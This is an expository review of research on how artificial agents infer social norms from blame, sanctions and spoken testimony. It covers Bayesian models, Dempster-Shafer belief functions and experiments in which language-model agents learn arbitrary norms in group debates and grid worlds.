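### Working out what happened from who got the blame

If people largely agree on what makes someone blameworthy, a listener should be able to infer the facts from the blame. Davis and colleagues tested this in three sets of experiments.

In the first, 50 people read 15 short stories in which a character blamed one person more than another. In one story, Andrew's group fails an assignment and he blames George more than Amanda. Participants had to say which of the two had not tried very hard. In other stories, they had to say who had been more able to help, who had known about a problem, who had acted on purpose or who was the closer friend. On average, participants chose the person the researchers had predicted in 13.16 of the 15 stories.

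The second set dealt with praise. Participants saw 48 maps of people who picked up a coffee for a co-worker on the way to the office, and rated how much praise each person deserved. In one example, the trip took 23 units of effort, 10 more than going straight to work. A model based on the extra effort correlated with the average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.68 for a model based on the total effort. A model that used both correlated at 0.93.

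Another 50 people learned how much praise someone had received and judged which of two routes the person had taken. They drew systematic conclusions, but the total effort influenced them more than it had influenced the people who gave the ratings. Some may have just compared the lengths of the two routes.

The third set used a harder problem. Three fishermen must each decide, without talking to each other, whether to fish or to clear fallen trees from the road. They differ in strength, and they can sell their fish only if the road is clear. When the group does worse than it could have, the model calculates each man's blame as:

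blame = β₁ × (1 − p) + β₂ × 1 / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability that a fisherman who reasoned about the others would have made the same choice, and n is the number of other fishermen who would also have had to choose differently for a change in his choice to give the best result. If changing his choice alone would have been enough, n is 0 and the second fraction is 1. The researchers fitted the weights β₁ and β₂ to people's ratings.

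Across 60 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average blame ratings, compared with 0.77 for the first part alone and 0.73 for the second alone. Another 50 people saw how much blame each fisherman received and inferred missing facts, such as how many trees blocked the road or what one of the men had done. Davis and colleagues predicted these answers by inverting the blame model with Bayes' rule, and the version with both parts again fitted best.

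The participants judged simple hypothetical cases, and Davis and colleagues accept that they may have used rules of thumb instead of anything like Bayes' rule. Unlike a newcomer, the participants also already knew the relevant norms. They knew that members of a group should do their share, so Andrew's blame pointed to George's lack of effort. If a librarian scolds only one of two callers, a visitor who knows about the ban on calls may infer that the other caller had an excuse. A robot that doesn't know the rule might instead infer that the library forbids only loud calls.

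### An emergency call that nobody scolds

The library robot's basic calculation, which did not account for excuses, lowered the probability of a ban from 0.2 to about 0.10 after one call that drew no scolding.

Now suppose the robot knows that the call was an emergency. If there is a ban, the librarian would scold such a caller with probability 0.1 instead of the usual 0.6. If there isn't, the probability is still 0.05. When she says nothing, the probability of a ban becomes:

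(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 0.19

The robot's belief in a ban hardly changes, because a librarian would probably leave this caller alone whether or not calls were banned. Allowing for the excuse makes more difference when such calls are repeated. In a hospital library, where doctors often take urgent calls, the robot might see five in a row go unscolded. Its probability of a ban then falls to 0.16 if it allows for the excuse, but to 0.003 if it doesn't, in which case it may tell the next visitor that he is free to chat on his phone.

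Ignoring excuses can also lead a robot to overestimate the probability of a ban. If the librarian scolded an emergency caller, that probability should rise from 0.2 to 0.33, but the robot that treats all calls alike would raise it to 0.75.

The robot often won't know whether a call was an emergency. Suppose it gives an emergency a probability of 0.50, whether or not there is a ban. If one call then goes unscolded, the robot lowers its probability of a ban to 0.15 but raises its probability of an emergency only to 0.53. A regular visitor who is certain of the ban would raise the probability of an emergency to 0.69 after the same call.

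The robot may also be unsure whether the caller broke a rule and had an excuse, or whether the rule makes an exception for emergencies. The caller's behaviour can be evidence of a rule. If the man with chest pains apologises to the people around him, he presumably thinks there is something to apologise for. Suppose callers in an emergency apologise with probability 0.7 if there is a ban and 0.2 if there isn't, whatever the librarian does. His apology would then raise the robot's probability of a ban from 0.19 to 0.45.

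### Letting the target explain

If the target can state its excuse, a learner doesn't have to guess it. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that justify their actions before others decide whether to sanction them. Each agent decides whether to let its owner's phone ring. It stores norms as if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring", and learns from rewards and sanctions how much each rule is worth. A genetic algorithm produces new rules by combining and altering the best ones.

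In their running example, Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent follows three relevant norms: ring for urgent calls, ring for family and ignore calls in meetings. The first two together outweigh the third, so the phone rings. The exchange then works as follows:

1. Alice's agent presents the two norms that support ringing.
2. Charlie's agent discards any that it doesn't follow itself. It has no norm about family, so only the norm about urgent calls is left.
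3. It weighs that norm against the ban on calls in meetings, using its own values.
4. If it would have let the phone ring too, it doesn't sanction Alice. Otherwise it does, and her agent lowers its opinion of the norms that led it to ring.

Agrawal and colleagues compared these agents with others that learned norms but couldn't explain themselves, and with agents that followed a fixed list. They measured cohesion, the share of an agent's actions that the people affected saw as complying with norms. "Pragmatic" agents care equally about everyone's payoff, "selfish" ones only about their own and "considerate" ones only about other people's:

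| Society | Fixed norms | Learned norms, no explanations | Learned norms and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 27% | 56% | 89% |
| Selfish | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Considerate | 27% | 70% | 77% |
| Mixed | 27% | 58% | 78% |

Explanations increased cohesion in every society, but higher cohesion doesn't always mean that behaviour improved. In the selfish society, the same norms emerged with and without explanations. Cohesion rose because selfish neighbours accepted selfish reasons that they would also have acted on.

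The researchers also set the payoffs by hand. A neighbour loses one point when a phone rings in the library, but gains one instead if they accept the explanation. With payoffs like these, the pragmatic agents that could explain themselves settled on letting the phone ring for every call everywhere, even in the library, a result that would suit few real libraries.

Unlike people, these agents also can't invent an excuse, because they present the norms that actually led to their choice. A library that accepted every claim of an emergency would probably receive many false ones. The agents don't handle accidents either. The evaluator considers what it would have done in the target's place, without estimating what the target intended or could have foreseen.

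In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose a fuller exchange in which software agents and people can demand explanations from each other. They take its three phases from research on accountability in human institutions. An agent first gives an account of what it did, then answers questions and defends itself, and finally receives a judgement. The agent can point to mitigating circumstances, and the judgement can lead to a remedy other than a sanction, such as repairing the damage or changing a procedure.

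In a fictional earthquake response, a supply robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot replies that it made way for a rescue robot and then ran into an obstacle that wasn't on its map. It hadn't requested a new map because its norms allowed this only when the old one was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator doesn't punish the robot, but she lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots. An onlooker that saw only the late delivery and the lack of a sanction might have concluded that lateness didn't matter.

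Nobody has built this system, which Cranefield and Oren present as a research agenda, but part of the first phase exists. They describe software by Baldoni and colleagues that extends JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents, so that agents can request accounts from each other and use them to recover when something goes wrong. In that software, an account is a sequence of events, and the agents share a view of the task. Open-ended debate between agents with different knowledge and norms is still a research problem. Agents would also have to decide in advance what to record. For example, a library robot that leaves a book on a table would need to store its reason in case the librarian asks the next day.

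## How can a learner represent uncertainty about what another person thinks is right?

The calculations so far gave the library robot a probability for each possible rule, motive and excuse. In 2024, Olson and Forbus objected that norm learners neglect other people's minds. They also argued that ordinary probabilities are unsuitable for weighing such possibilities, and proposed belief functions, which can leave part of the weight uncommitted.

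### Is the objection fair?

Olson and Forbus object that earlier approaches mostly learn external responses, such as praise, rather than internal beliefs, "and/or" that they overlook ambiguous statements and the reliability of the speaker. Only part of this objection may apply to a given system. Olson and Forbus also acknowledge that some of EMIL-A's designers briefly discuss reliability.

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), gives a fuller version of the theory and explains why the distinction matters. An observer can check whether enough people demand compliance with a norm, or whether an authority backs it, but cannot check in the same way whether a speaker believes what she says.

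The objection cites two works as examples, one of which is the 2015 trust framework from *Trusting Norms*, by Hamid, Ahmad and colleagues. The framework rates a norm by factors such as adoption and authority, and none of them is a belief, so the first part of the objection fits. The part about reliability fits less well, because the framework also counts reputation.

The other example, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), is hard to criticise for learning only external responses. Its algorithm learned from survey participants' answers to questions such as "Are you permitted to do this here?", which are stated judgements, not praise. Its data format also includes a reliability weight for each source, although the researchers gave every source the same weight in practice.

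But Sarathy and colleagues also plan to learn from behaviour, and they would count a student reading in a library as endorsing the norm that reading is allowed there. By the same logic, a visitor who takes a call at his table would count as endorsing phone calls there, even if he felt guilty about it. The objection is to inferring beliefs from conduct in this way.

The objection leaves out the Bayesian models that infer desires or a punisher's motives. Anyone who thinks, as Leibo and colleagues do, that norms are patterns of sanctioning also has little reason to accept it.

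### Two reports about one librarian

Belief functions come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose the library robot is trying to learn what one librarian thinks of phone calls in the reading room. The theory starts with a frame, a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Here the frame is {wrong, fine}.

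The robot then distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers. Mass on {wrong} or {fine} supports that answer alone. Mass on the whole frame, {wrong, fine}, favors neither answer, so it measures how much the evidence leaves undecided.

A colleague tells the robot that the librarian thinks calls are wrong. The robot rates this report's reliability at 0.7, so it puts 0.7 on {wrong} and leaves 0.3 on the frame. The 0.3 doesn't go to "fine", because an unreliable colleague may still be right by accident. A second, independent report is that she thinks calls are fine. The robot rates its reliability at 0.4, so it puts 0.4 on {fine} and leaves 0.6 on the frame.

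Dempster's rule combines the two. The robot multiplies each mass in the first report by each mass in the second and gives the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common:

| | Second report: fine (0.4) | Second report: uncommitted (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First report: wrong (0.7) | Conflict: 0.28 | Wrong: 0.42 |
| First report: uncommitted (0.3) | Fine: 0.12 | Uncommitted: 0.18 |

"Wrong" and "fine" have nothing in common, so 0.28 of the mass lands on an impossible combination. The rule discards this conflict, K, and divides everything else by 1 − K:

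- wrong: 0.42 / 0.72 ≈ 0.58
- fine: 0.12 / 0.72 ≈ 0.17
- uncommitted: 0.18 / 0.72 = 0.25

The theory gives each answer two numbers. Its belief is the mass that directly supports it, and its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it:

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

"Wrong" therefore has a belief of 0.58 and a plausibility of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. The gap between them is the 0.25 that remains uncommitted.

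A robot that used Bayes' rule would end up with one number. Suppose it starts with even odds and assumes that an unreliable reporter says "wrong" or "fine" at random. The first reporter would then say "wrong" with probability 0.85 if the librarian thinks calls are wrong, and 0.15 if she doesn't. The second would say "fine" with probability 0.3 if she thinks they are wrong, and 0.7 if she doesn't. The probability that she thinks calls are wrong becomes:

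(0.5 × 0.85 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.7) ≈ 0.71

This is halfway between 0.58 and 0.83, so the two methods agree about which way the evidence points. The interval also shows how much evidence there is. A robot that has heard nothing gives "wrong" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. For a robot that has heard two contradictory reports, each with a reliability of 0.9, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, but the first robot only needs to ask somebody, while the second needs to find out why its informants disagree.

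The Bayesian answer can fall outside the interval. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same two reports would have raised it to 0.38, well below the interval. This can happen because belief and plausibility measure only the support that the reports provide, not what the robot thought beforehand.

### Norms with intervals

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach an interval to each norm. In one of their examples, the norm that talking is forbidden in the library has the interval [0.3, 0.6]. The centre is the learner's best estimate of whether the norm applies, and the width reflects how much evidence it has. Each norm has its own context, so the learner can hold different beliefs about talking in a library and in a boardroom.

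In the survey, people's judgments of what is permitted depended on context. An earlier group of participants had listed what people may do in various scenes. Sarathy and colleagues then showed new participants a library and asked whether various actions were permitted there. The new participants accepted the seven actions most often listed for libraries in 99% of their answers, but accepted running, eating and five more actions listed for other places in only 43%.

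The algorithm learns one type of norm at a time, in this case permissions:

1. It gives every possible permission the interval [0, 1], which stands for complete ignorance.
2. It takes one person's answers about all the actions in a scene.
3. For each action, it works out what those answers imply. A clear "yes" has a belief and plausibility of 1, and a clear "no" has 0 for both.
4. It moves both ends of the old interval towards that value.

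The last step is a weighted average:

new Bel = p₁ × old Bel + p₂ × Bel from the answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add to 1, and the same formula applies to plausibility. If p₂ is 0.1, a "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. Each answer makes the interval 10% narrower, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. The interval's width therefore depends on how many people have answered, and disagreement affects only its centre.

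In the demonstration, two simulated agents learned from the survey answers as if they were walking through a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway, so it counted what it learned there towards both rooms. These are some of the intervals they ended up with:

| Is it permitted? | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
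| Reading in the library | 100% | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

Agent 1's intervals are wide but contain the true percentages. Where it had no data, it stayed completely uncommitted. Agent 2's intervals for talking miss the true figure in both rooms. They are narrower because the agent counted some answers twice, once for each room. Sarathy and colleagues expected the narrowing, and they suggest that an agent could detect such errors by comparing its intervals with human consensus. Without that comparison, a robot would have no sign that its narrow interval was wrong. The results come from single runs, so they show how the algorithm works but not how reliable it is.

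### A norm is not a belief

An agent can't use its interval for a norm as an interval for one person's belief. Suppose Agent 1 went on to collect thousands of answers about talking in the library. Its interval would narrow to around 0.42, the share of people who think talking is allowed. The agent would then be almost certain of the community's opinion, but if it met someone from that community, it still wouldn't know whether she thinks talking is allowed.

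A learner can also be certain what each person believes and still be unsure whether the group has a norm. Suppose the library robot knows for certain that six of ten librarians think phone calls are wrong and four think they are fine. It may still be unsure whether the library has a norm against calls, since that depends on how many people a norm needs and whether the librarians demand compliance from each other.

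Someone who answers "no" to Sarathy and colleagues' question, "Are you permitted to do this here?", may be stating the library's rule rather than her own opinion. A librarian who finds the phone ban silly would presumably still answer "no".

### Learning beliefs from what people say

Olson and Forbus's theory starts from individual beliefs and works up to a group. Olson calls its central device a deontic belief function. Its frame has three possible answers, which are that the group considers an action required, optional or forbidden in some context. The evidence is normative testimony, meaning statements about what people should or may do. The learner records who spoke, what they said and in what circumstances.

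The running example is an invented island society, the Flarps. A visitor wants to know whether the Flarps think people must wear shoes in public. Her friend Karli, who lives there, whispers in the library, "You don't have to wear shoes in public." Later, a boss scolds a barista called Demarcus, who then yells at a customer, "Put on your shoes!"

Karli's statement is ambiguous because shoes that are not required may be either optional or forbidden. A belief function can put the mass on the set {optional, forbidden} without dividing it between the two. The visitor rates Karli's reliability at 0.9, because people can speak freely in the library. She rates Demarcus's at only 0.3, because his boss had just put him under pressure.

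Their statements conflict, so K is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. After the visitor divides by 1 − K, or 0.73, "not required" has a mass of 0.86, "required" has 0.04 and 0.10 is uncommitted. The belief in "not required" is 0.86 and its plausibility is 0.96. Their midpoint, 0.91, is above the threshold of 0.9 that the earlier sentence learner also used, so the visitor accepts the conclusion. Olson chose this threshold arbitrarily, and suggests that a lower one would make the learner more gullible and a higher one more sceptical.

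The theory sets six conditions, called axioms, that any method of combining testimony should meet:

- **Conjunctive pooling.** Statements that agree strengthen each other, and statements that disagree weaken each other.
- **Commutativity.** The order in which the learner combines statements makes no difference once it has judged their reliability.
- **Associativity.** The way the learner groups the statements makes no difference either, so it can add new ones as they arrive.
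- **Idempotence.** Going over the same statement twice adds nothing.
- **No dictators.** One speaker's statement can't completely erase another's.
- **Deontic consistency.** The learner never concludes both that the group thinks an action is required and that it thinks the action is not.

Dempster's rule meets the first three but not idempotence or the ban on dictators. If the visitor had given Karli a reliability of 1, Demarcus's statement would have had no effect. The theory therefore has the learner move a little of a statement's mass, 0.1 by default, to the whole frame when the statement leaves no mass uncommitted. The learner also tracks which statements it has combined, so that it doesn't count any of them twice.

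### Why not ordinary probability?

Olson argues against two ways of using probabilities. The first is to count statements. If half the Flarps say that shoes are forbidden and half say they are optional, the learner could conclude that opinion is evenly split. But this assumes that people believe what they say. A meat-eater with no qualms might say that eating animals is wrong because he is having dinner with vegans.

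The second is Bayes' rule, which needs a prior probability that Demarcus thinks shoes are required. It also needs the probability that he would say they are required if he thought so, and the probability that he would say it if he didn't. Olson argues that nobody has the data for these numbers, because we can't observe beliefs the way we observe dice rolls. Olson and Forbus had raised a similar problem with their 2021 system, asking where a prior distribution of people's attitudes would come from.

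A Bayesian could start by treating all the answers as equally likely, but Olson considers this too strong an assumption. Probabilities must also add up to 1, so if the evidence gives a probability of 1/3 that Demarcus thinks shoes are required, the probability that he doesn't must be 2/3, even if nothing he said or did suggested this.

A learner may not know how likely a person is to hold a belief, but it may be able to estimate how likely that person is to speak truthfully in the circumstances. A belief function starts from this easier estimate. For example, Karli, who is a Flarp, said in the library that shoes are not required. If she speaks her mind in the library, and if a group believes what its members believe, then the Flarps believe that shoes are not required. If the probability that Karli speaks her mind there is 0.9, the argument is sound with probability 0.9. With probability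 0.1 it fails and supports no answer.

The learner estimates how often it would state its real beliefs in the speaker's position, and assumes that the speaker is equally truthful. Olson calls this hypothesis "As Reliable as Me". Olson also considers checking what people say against what they do, but rejects this because people don't always act on their beliefs. For example, Demarcus might sincerely think that everyone should wear shoes and still go barefoot.

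### What Olson proved and tested

The proof of deontic consistency relies on the fact that the midpoints for any answer A and for "not A" add up to 1, because the plausibility of A is 1 minus the belief in "not A". If the threshold is above 0.5, the two midpoints can't both reach it. Olson uses this to show that the usual relations between required, optional and forbidden hold for the beliefs that the learner attributes to a group. For example, if the learner concludes that the Flarps think an action is required, it can also conclude that they think it is permitted.

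The theory deliberately leaves out one common rule of deontic logic. If harming people is forbidden and war involves harming people, the rule implies that war is forbidden. But a population can condemn harm and accept war, and a learner that applied the rule would attribute to people a consistency they don't have.

Olson also shows that the time needed to work out a belief grows in proportion to the number of statements, which should be manageable for a real system. These proofs cover consistency and speed, but they don't establish that the learner's conclusions about the Flarps will be true.

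The dissertation adds an implementation and tests it on the 109 norms from the Inverted World experiment, this time without inverting them. The system got all 109 right.

This is weaker support for the theory than a perfect score suggests. Every statement had a reliability of 0.9, so the test did not include the difference in reliability that separates Karli from Demarcus. Olson also did not compare the system's conclusions with what any real population privately believed. The implementation processes all its evidence in one batch, even though associativity was meant to let a learner add evidence as it arrives.

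### A Bayesian reply

Bayesians can represent ignorance too, by using a distribution over probabilities. Suppose the robot wants to know what share of librarians think phone calls are wrong. If it has asked nobody, it can treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If it then asks 100 librarians and 50 say phone calls are wrong, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The standard deviation distinguishes ignorance from an even split, much as the width of an interval does.

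Olson could answer that treating every share as equally likely is itself a prior, and that nothing justifies it. This worry is reasonable when a learner has little evidence, because the prior then has a large effect on the answer. In the example of the two reports, changing the prior from 0.5 to 0.2 changed the answer from 0.71 to 0.38.

The claim that the necessary probabilities cannot be obtained seems too strong. Tan and Ong asked people how likely someone would be to return a tray under various conditions, and used the answers in their Bayesian model. "As Reliable as Me" also supplies something close to the probabilities Bayes' rule needs. A learner that can estimate how often it would state its real belief under pressure from a boss can presumably also estimate how often it would say "put on your shoes" without believing it.

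Belief functions are practical because the learner needs only one number for each speaker, but they don't let it treat a statement as evidence against itself. If the robot gives a practical joker a reliability of 0, all his mass goes to the frame and his words have no effect, as they should. But if a reader always says the opposite of what he thinks, his calling the phone ban a fine idea is evidence that he dislikes it. Bayes' rule would let the robot draw that conclusion, while lowering the reader's reliability can only make the robot ignore him.

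### When speakers disagree

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule can give strange results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one report assigns 0.99 to the librarian thinking that readers are required to greet staff and 0.01 to her thinking it optional. Another assigns 0.99 to forbidden and 0.01 to optional. The only answer they share is "optional", so the rule gives it all the mass, even though each report assigned it only 0.01.

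The built-in doubt fixes this. If the learner first moves 0.1 of each report's mass to the frame, "required" and "forbidden" get 0.47 each and "optional" gets 0.01. But the learner makes this correction only when a report leaves no mass uncommitted. If each report had left 0.00001 of its mass on the frame, the learner would not correct it, and "optional" would still get more than 0.8.

More ordinary disagreement causes a bigger problem. Suppose the visitor asks ten Flarps and gives each a reliability of 0.9. Six say that shoes are required and four say they are optional. Dempster's rule gives "required" a mass of 0.99, "optional" 0.01 and almost nothing to the frame. The visitor would be nearly certain that the Flarps think shoes are required, even though four of the ten said they are optional. The theory's ban on dictators doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the minority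 keep some mass, however little.

This happens because the frame represents the Flarps as sharing a single belief. If two speakers contradict each other, the rule treats at least one of them as unreliable. That makes sense when both reports are about the same librarian, who can't think calls both wrong and fine, but not when two librarians are each describing their own opinion. Sarathy and colleagues' averaging method handles this second case better. With enough answers, its estimate would settle near 0.6, the share who think shoes are required. But it would not distinguish honest speakers from those under pressure unless somebody gave them different weights.

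Olson also acknowledges a risk of prejudice, because the system attributes the group's belief to members who have never said anything. For example, it would assume that a Flarp it has just met agrees with Karli. To address this, Olson proposes drawing conclusions only about people who have given testimony.

### When evidence is not independent

Dempster's rule requires independent evidence, and people's statements often aren't independent. If the robot hears from two colleagues that the librarian thinks calls are wrong, and rates each report at 0.7, the combined belief is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If the second colleague was only repeating what the first had told him, the belief should have stayed at 0.7. The learner's record of statements it has already combined doesn't prevent this error, because the two reports are different statements.

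One speaker can also outweigh the rest by speaking repeatedly. If Demarcus shouted at a second customer, the midpoint for "not required" would fall from 0.91 to 0.86, and the visitor would no longer accept it. By his seventh shout, "required" would have more support than "not required", although each shout had a reliability of just 0.3 and all came from the same boss. A learner would make the same mistake if it became surer of a phone ban each time one hostile librarian scolded somebody. Olson suggests counting only each person's most recent statement, which would solve this problem but not the one with the two colleagues.

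### When people don't mean what they say

The theory allows for insincerity, and it gives sensible results for Demarcus as long as the learner knows how much to discount what he says. Working that out is a serious difficulty for an artificial learner. A person can imagine being scolded by a boss and guess that she would say almost anything to make it stop. A robot that has never feared losing a job might conclude that it would always tell the truth, and so give Demarcus a reliability close to 1. Olson calls this a "cold start" problem and suggests that giving agents needs and desires like ours might solve it, but leaves the question open.

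The method can also mislead people. A visitor who always says what she thinks would believe a polite host who says she may keep her shoes on. She is right about how truthful she would be in his place, but wrong to assume that he is equally truthful.

The theory doesn't yet cover most of the reactions the objection mentions. It treats Demarcus's demand as testimony, but his boss's scolding only as a reason to doubt him. The visitor could have treated the scolding as evidence in its own right, since the boss may have been angry that a customer was barefoot. Olson plans to extend the theory to rewards and to what a learner sees others do. Until then, inferring beliefs from sanctions requires something like Radkani and colleagues' model of the punisher's motives, which relies on the priors that Olson wanted to avoid.

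## How well do language-model agents learn norms from sanctions?

A language model, a program trained to predict text, has one advantage over Olson's visitor to the Flarps because it has been trained on a vast amount of testimony about norms before it interacts with anyone. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such models already know. In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or reading in church, and the models predicted the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants.

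The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as rating waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 out of 9, when people rated it 7.7. But the models predict familiar norms well enough to spoil a test of learning. If a language model controlled the library robot and inferred that visitors must not take phone calls, nobody could tell whether it had learned this from the librarian or from its earlier training.

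Two research projects from 2026 avoid this problem by using arbitrary rules, which a model can't have memorised as the norms of a particular community and so has to learn during the experiment. The rules are arbitrary only for this reason, whereas Köster and colleagues found that a pointless rule could help agents learn to enforce a useful one.

### A community that ignores rule-breakers

In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer joins two other agents to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Each agent writes an answer with its reasoning, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer over three rounds. The two established agents know a norm and always follow it. They share their reasoning if the newcomer's message also follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning, so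 it can benefit from learning the norm.

The researchers wrote 48 norms. They adapted 38 from the kind of instructions used to test whether models follow them, such as including a musical note or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other 10 use invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Some of the 38 resemble things chatbots often write anyway, such as opening with "Great question!", so an agent could occasionally comply by accident.

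The newcomer starts by watching and takes part more and more over 50 questions. The simplest version of the newcomer has only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers ran it on a much stronger Claude Sonnet model, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

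- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the way the established agents write, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to follow it.
- Contrastive looks for differences between messages that follow the norm and messages that led to a refusal.
- Theory of Mind, the module described earlier, combines its estimates of what each established agent believes with a record of the newcomer's own belief and what it is still unsure about.

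The modules ran on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. All four designs improved on memory alone, but the results depended heavily on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for each of the other two. Infer + Edit varied especially widely, from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma. Direct Edit had the highest average of the four designs, at 61%.

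The type of norm mattered as well:

| What the norm required | How often the newcomer complied |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a set number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a common word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

A low score can mean that the module never inferred the norm, or that it did but then miscounted. Small differences in wording also had large effects. With Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer complied 62% of the time when it had to begin with "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when it had to begin with "zorbax". The two norms have the same form, so success on one arbitrary norm is a poor predictor of success on another.

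The comparison doesn't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that agents need an explicit structure for learning norms. They never told the memory-only agent that the group has a norm, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. In contrast, their instructions for three of the modules state that there is a hidden rule to find, and those for Direct Edit are to match the other agents' messages. Some of the improvement may have come from these hints. Adding one sentence about the hidden rule to the memory-only agent's instructions would have helped to show how much.

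### Copying what nobody enforces

People in a real community also do many things that no norm requires. To imitate this, the researchers gave the established agents personal habits that had no effect on whether they answered the newcomer. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent writes entirely in lower case and another often uses exclamation marks.

The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm. The combinations of module and model that followed the norm most often also tended to copy habits the most, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use sanctions, copied somewhat less. But in one run where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module listed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. In another,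 where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module omitted the star and listed "velmish" as required.

Copying everything can be sensible. A guest who can't tell which of her hosts' habits matter might copy all of them to be safe, and in this experiment an extra star carried no penalty. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the others' messages. The written descriptions are stronger evidence of a failure to learn, because concluding that the group requires "velmish" is a mistake even if writing the word carries no penalty.

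A newcomer could experiment to find out what the group enforces. Suppose it has noticed the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and knows that exactly one of them is required. It could first send a message with only the lightning bolt and the star. If the others answer, one of those two is the norm, and a second message with only the lightning bolt would show which. If they refuse, a second message with only "side" would show whether the norm is "side" or "velmish". Two messages are enough, but none of the modules plans experiments like this.

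To test whether newcomers would be more selective if copying habits used up limited space, the researchers capped the newcomers' messages at 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or working through a dozen numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both fell by more than half.

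Children seem to handle this better. *Reading the Room* cites a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when they lost something by copying.

### Did it help to estimate other agents' beliefs?

The Theory of Mind module comes closest to what Olson and Forbus asked for, because it keeps a separate estimate of what each agent believes. The researchers compared it with Infer + Edit on six of the norms, using Qwen3 8B for both. The newcomer followed the norm 20.0% of the time with Theory of Mind and 2.1% of the time with Infer + Edit.

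This apparently large advantage is uncertain because each norm had only one run per module, and the standard error of the 20.0% was 14.8 percentage points. With six norms, an error that large suggests that most of the average came from a single norm. For example, if the newcomer had followed one norm 95% of the time and the other five 5% of the time, the mean would be 20% and the standard error 15 points.

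The comparison also does not show that estimating beliefs made the difference. Besides estimating beliefs, the Theory of Mind module compares the newcomer's messages with the others' and criticises its own earlier guesses. It also makes five calls to the language model after each debate, while Infer + Edit makes one. No version of the module left out only the belief estimates.

The researchers tested two additions. One estimated what the established agents thought about the newcomer, such as whether it knew the norm, and the other asked for confidence scores. Neither raised norm-following by more than about one point, and the two together raised it by half a point. The researchers kept the simpler version. Direct Edit, which doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, still had the best average in the main experiment.

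The experiment was also a weak test of the theory-of-mind module, because both established agents know the norm, always follow it and refuse to answer for the same reason. A correct estimate of one agent's belief is therefore also correct for the other. The module could help more in a group where one agent was mistaken about the norm or bore a grudge.

Some details of the design probably also held it back. It receives the established agents' messages without author labels, which makes it harder to recognise a habit as belonging to one agent. It is also instructed to ignore differences in length, even though one of the six norms is to write fewer than 30 words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that modelling other minds helps with learning norms.

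### Learning the rules of a café

Li and colleagues test stronger models in NormGym, where the newcomer moves around a grid instead of writing messages. The grid represents a place such as a café, and the newcomer has to reach two goals in order, such as a seat and then a door. Other agents on the grid have their own goals. At each step, the newcomer can move one square or wait. If any agent breaks the hidden norm, a red cross appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

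There are 50 norms in four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding one of the doors.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when they move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag.
- Allocation norms share out seats, doors and space, sometimes according to the colour of an agent's shirt.

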